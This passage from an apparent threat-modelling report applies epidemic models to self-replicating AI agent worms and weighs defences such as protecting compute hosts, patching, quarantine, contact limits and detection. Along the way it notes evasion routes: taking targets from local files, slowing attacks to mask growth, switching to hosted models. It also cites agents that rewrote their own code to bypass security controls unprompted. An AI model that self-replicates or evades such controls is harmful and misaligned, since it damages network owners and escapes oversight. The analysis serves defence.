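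An attacker whose first release dies out can try again. If introductions are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $x^n$. Under the simple formula, the chance that all fail is 3% for five introductions at an $R_c$ of 2, and 16% for ten introductions at an $R_c$ of 1.2. Real introductions wouldn't be fully independent, because defenders might learn from the first, but chance extinction still offers little lasting protection against an attacker who keeps releasing the agent. When $R_c$ is below 1, every introduction eventually dies out, although a steady supply of them can keep some machines infected, as with Mirai.

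### What defenders gain from scarce hardware

In the same example, a compute host supports 20 agents, which together infect 100 machines before the host's owner removes them. Two of those 100 machines are compute hosts. If defenders protect half of the vulnerable compute hosts, so that attacks on them fail, the agents on each host capture only one new compute host and $R_c$ falls to 1. The protected hosts make up 1% of all vulnerable machines.

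Without the hardware limit, each infected machine would infect five others, and defenders would have to protect 80% of all vulnerable machines to achieve the same result. The limit lowers the reproduction number, so defenders patching machines at random would have to cover only 50% of them. The rest of the reduction comes from knowing which machines to protect.

The next table, an illustration, compares ways to bring this outbreak from an $R_c$ of 2 down to 1.

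| Measure | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Protect compute hosts | Half of them, or 1% of vulnerable machines |
| Patch machines at random | 50% of vulnerable machines |
| Protect only pivot-only devices | 80% of vulnerable machines |
| Clean infected compute hosts sooner | Within 2.5 days on average instead of 5 |
| Clean infected pivot-only devices sooner | Within about 22 hours on average instead of 5 days |
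| Cut infected devices off from the model | 82% of pivot-only devices |
| Limit how many agents each compute host can serve | 10 instead of 20 |
| Restrict which machines agents can attack | Enough to halve successful attacks |

Measures aimed at pivot-only devices have little effect because the agent already has more of these devices than its compute hosts can serve. Protecting devices does not change $R_c$ until about 60% of all vulnerable machines are safe. Segmentation that cuts devices off from the model has a similar problem. Blocking half of the connections was enough in the earlier pivot-chain example, but the hosts there had unlimited capacity, so every connected device added to the spread.

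Even if each compute host could serve 100 agents, defenders would have to protect only 1.8% of vulnerable machines, which is 90% of the compute hosts. But missing a few of these hosts could let an outbreak grow. Suppose a company with 1,000 vulnerable machines has secured 10 of its 20 compute hosts and brought $R_c$ to exactly 1. One forgotten server that can serve 50 agents would raise it to 1.25.

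A company can list its own hardware, though the list may be longer than it expects. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* (2026) warns that a worm could use an employee's unmonitored "AI PC" for computing power. Nobody has a list of all the hardware on the internet, so the 1% figure is a realistic goal inside an organization but not for the internet as a whole.

### Patching and reaction times

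The table ignores two problems with patching. The first is that attackers often have a head start. Kutscher reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, which are the ones that matter here.

Agents can also exploit new flaws quickly. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws disclosed after their model's training ended, and gave the worm public information about those flaws. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. They conclude that such a worm could start exploiting a newly published flaw within hours.

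A machine is also safe only when its owner has fixed every weakness the agent can use. If each machine has two such weaknesses and owners fix each one 70% of the time, independently, only 49% of machines are fully protected, just short of the 50% that random patching requires in the example. Some machines never get patches. Forrester says patching "falls apart" for legacy systems and recommends blocking attacks on them in other ways.

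Blocking infected machines can contain an outbreak without a patch if it happens soon enough. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded that containing an internet-wide worm requires action within minutes. According to CAIDA, to hold a worm that sends 10 probes a second to 10% of vulnerable machines after a day, defenders would have to block each infected machine in under 25 minutes or start filtering out the worm's traffic in under three hours.

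Defenders would have more time to stop an agent that reasons about each target than to stop a worm like Code Red. With as many vulnerable machines as Code Red had, each machine infected by a worm that sends 10 probes a second would infect about 1.3 others in 25 minutes. In the running example, the average infected machine infects 0.4 others a day, so it would take about three days to infect 1.3. Filtering traffic would be less useful than it was against Code Red, though, because an agent that writes its own attacks has no fixed content to filter.

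Older automatic defenses would catch some agents. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes a method that stops a scanning machine after fewer than 10 scans and rarely stops a machine by mistake. The Toronto worm might well have triggered such a system because it scanned its local network for targets. An agent might avoid triggering it by taking its targets from files on the infected machine instead.

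Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, proposed limiting how many different addresses a computer may contact over several weeks, a defense that doesn't require detecting the worm. If a fraction $p$ of all addresses belongs to vulnerable machines, a randomly scanning worm is certain to die out when the limit is at most $1/p$. For Code Red, $1/p$ is 11,930 addresses, far more than most computers need. They calculate that a limit of 10,000 would have given a 99% chance of keeping Code Red to fewer than 360 infected machines.

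Limiting contacts would be much less effective against agents, because they can search networks where vulnerable machines are common. If one machine in five on an office network is vulnerable and every infected machine can use a language model, whether its own or one running elsewhere, the same rule allows each machine only five contacts, too few for normal work. In the strict case, where only the 2% of infected machines that are compute hosts can pass the infection on, the rule allows 250. A contact limit could therefore work inside an office if infected machines can't use a model running elsewhere.

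### What defenders could detect

Air and colleagues list four signs of a self-replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new inference servers and network scanning. The first three come from the agent's need for hardware, so a conventional worm wouldn't produce them. They would also appear mainly on compute hosts, where removal affects the threshold most.

Their main objection to relying on these signs is that legitimate AI work looks similar. Suppose a research laboratory makes 1,000 ordinary model transfers a month and an agent makes two. An alarm that catches both of the agent's transfers but also goes off for 2% of the ordinary ones would give ten false alarms for each real one. In a law firm where nobody moves models, the same alarm would nearly always be right. So these signs are probably least reliable where compute hosts are most concentrated.

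Air and colleagues also found that their agents moved files in several ways and set up each copy differently, which makes it harder to write a precise detection rule. The Toronto worm was more consistent. It kept contacting its other copies, left new login keys on machines and reused stolen passwords. Forrester thinks it would probably have been easy to detect in a production network because it was slow and didn't hide, but its makers deliberately left out concealment. Neither experiment included defenders, so no one has measured how quickly a real security team would notice such an agent.

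The best substitute is data on human intruders, whose median time undetected was 14 days in 2025. Kutscher adds that organizations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before, and learned of it from someone else in the rest. Intrusions are harder to detect on routers and other network devices, which usually run no security software. One kind of malware stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which organizations typically keep logs. Pivot-only devices may be similarly hard to clear, which would leave an agent with places to attack from if it finds another compute host.

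An outbreak may be easier to detect than a single intruder because it involves many machines. If each infected machine has a 5% chance of being noticed on a given day, an organization with 20 of them has a 64% chance of noticing at least one that day. A competent investigation would then look for the rest. An organization would therefore probably remove many copies at once, and removal would speed up as the agent spread.

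### Which uncertainty matters most

The next table changes one value at a time from a baseline of $R_0 = 5$, $g = 2\%$, $m = 20$ and an average infection of five days. The baseline gives an $R_c$ of 2 and a final reach of 80%. Because $R_0$ depends on the removal rate, the first row changes how many machines an agent infects per day, and the last row changes only how long infections last.

| Quantity | Low value | High value | Value at the threshold |
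|---|---|---|---|
| $R_0$, through the infection rate | 1: $R_c$ = 0.4, dies out | 15: $R_c$ = 6, reaches over 99% | 2.5 |
| Compute share ($g$) | 0.1%: $R_c$ = 0.1, dies out | 5%: $R_c$ = 5, reaches 99% | 1% |
| Reasoning capacity ($m$) | 1: $R_c$ = 0.1, dies out | 50: $R_c$ = 5, reaches 99% | 10 |
| Average infection (1 / removal rate) | 17 hours: $R_c$ = 0.3, dies out | 110 weeks: $R_c$ = 310, reaches nearly all | 2.5 days |

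Any one of the four can change the conclusion on its own, and the range for each is plausible for some combination of model and network. But raising $g$ or $m$ stops helping the agent once every infected machine has all the reasoning it can use, so neither can push $R_c$ above 5, while longer infections can raise it without that limit.

The removal rate can also matter more than the others. The table below gives $R_c$ for different compute shares and infection lengths, assuming that an agent at full speed infects one machine a day and each compute host serves 20 agents. The shortest infection length comes from Witty and the longest from Conficker, and 20 days is the mean that corresponds to Mandiant's median of 14 days.

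| Compute share | 17 hours | 5 days | 20 days | 110 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 2% | 0.3 | 2 | 8 | 310 |
| 5% or more | 0.7 | 5 | 20 | 770 |

Over the full range seen in past worms, the removal rate affects whether an outbreak grows or dies out more than any other factor. If infections last 17 hours, the outbreak dies out even when every machine is a compute host, but if they last 110 weeks, it grows even when only one machine in 10,000 is a compute host.

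That range is probably too wide for compute hosts, since Conficker survived largely on old computers that could never have run a capable model. If infections on compute hosts last between two and 20 days, the compute share becomes the more important unknown. Across that range, the outbreak always dies out if the share is 0.1% and always grows if it is 5%. For shares in between, the outcome depends on the share, the duration of infection and $m$. If the only compute hosts on a network were gaming PCs that could each serve one agent, every $R_c$ in the first three rows would be 20 times lower.

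### When agents and defenders adapt

All these results treat the four quantities as fixed during an outbreak. Diekmann and colleagues list the equivalent assumption among the main weaknesses of standard epidemic models, because people change their behavior when they feel at risk and pathogens mutate. They consider it virtually impossible to separate the effects of these changes using outbreak data.

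An outbreak can infect far fewer machines if defenders react to it. Suppose the running example spreads with an $R_c$ of 2 until it has infected 10% of vulnerable machines, and owners then start removing infections twice as fast. $R_c$ drops to 1, and the outbreak ends after infecting about 29% of vulnerable machines instead of 80%. If owners react only after 30% have been infected, it infects about 49%.

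An agent could also adapt by attacking less often, which might keep it hidden for longer. If it infected one machine every three days instead of one a day, but lasted 20 days instead of five, $R_c$ would rise from 2 to 2.7. Infections would double more slowly, about every eight days instead of every three and a half, so defenders who tracked only the growth rate might wrongly think they were containing the outbreak.

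An outbreak that starts below the threshold could also grow if the agents adapt. At an $R_c$ of 0.8, each introduction leads on average to five infected compute hosts, counting the first. If the agent on each host had a 1% chance of finding a change that pushed $R_c$ above 1, and its copies inherited that change, roughly one introduction in 20 would produce such an agent. Guan and colleagues saw a limited form of this adaptation when their agents occasionally rewrote their own code to get past local security controls, without being instructed to improve themselves.

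A new way for the agent to run its model would hurt defenders most. In the example, protecting 1% of machines stops the outbreak only while the agent depends on captured compute hosts. If it switched to a hosted model or to one small enough for ordinary devices, and still attacked as effectively, $R_c$ would return to nearly 5 and defenders would again have to protect about 80% of vulnerable machines.
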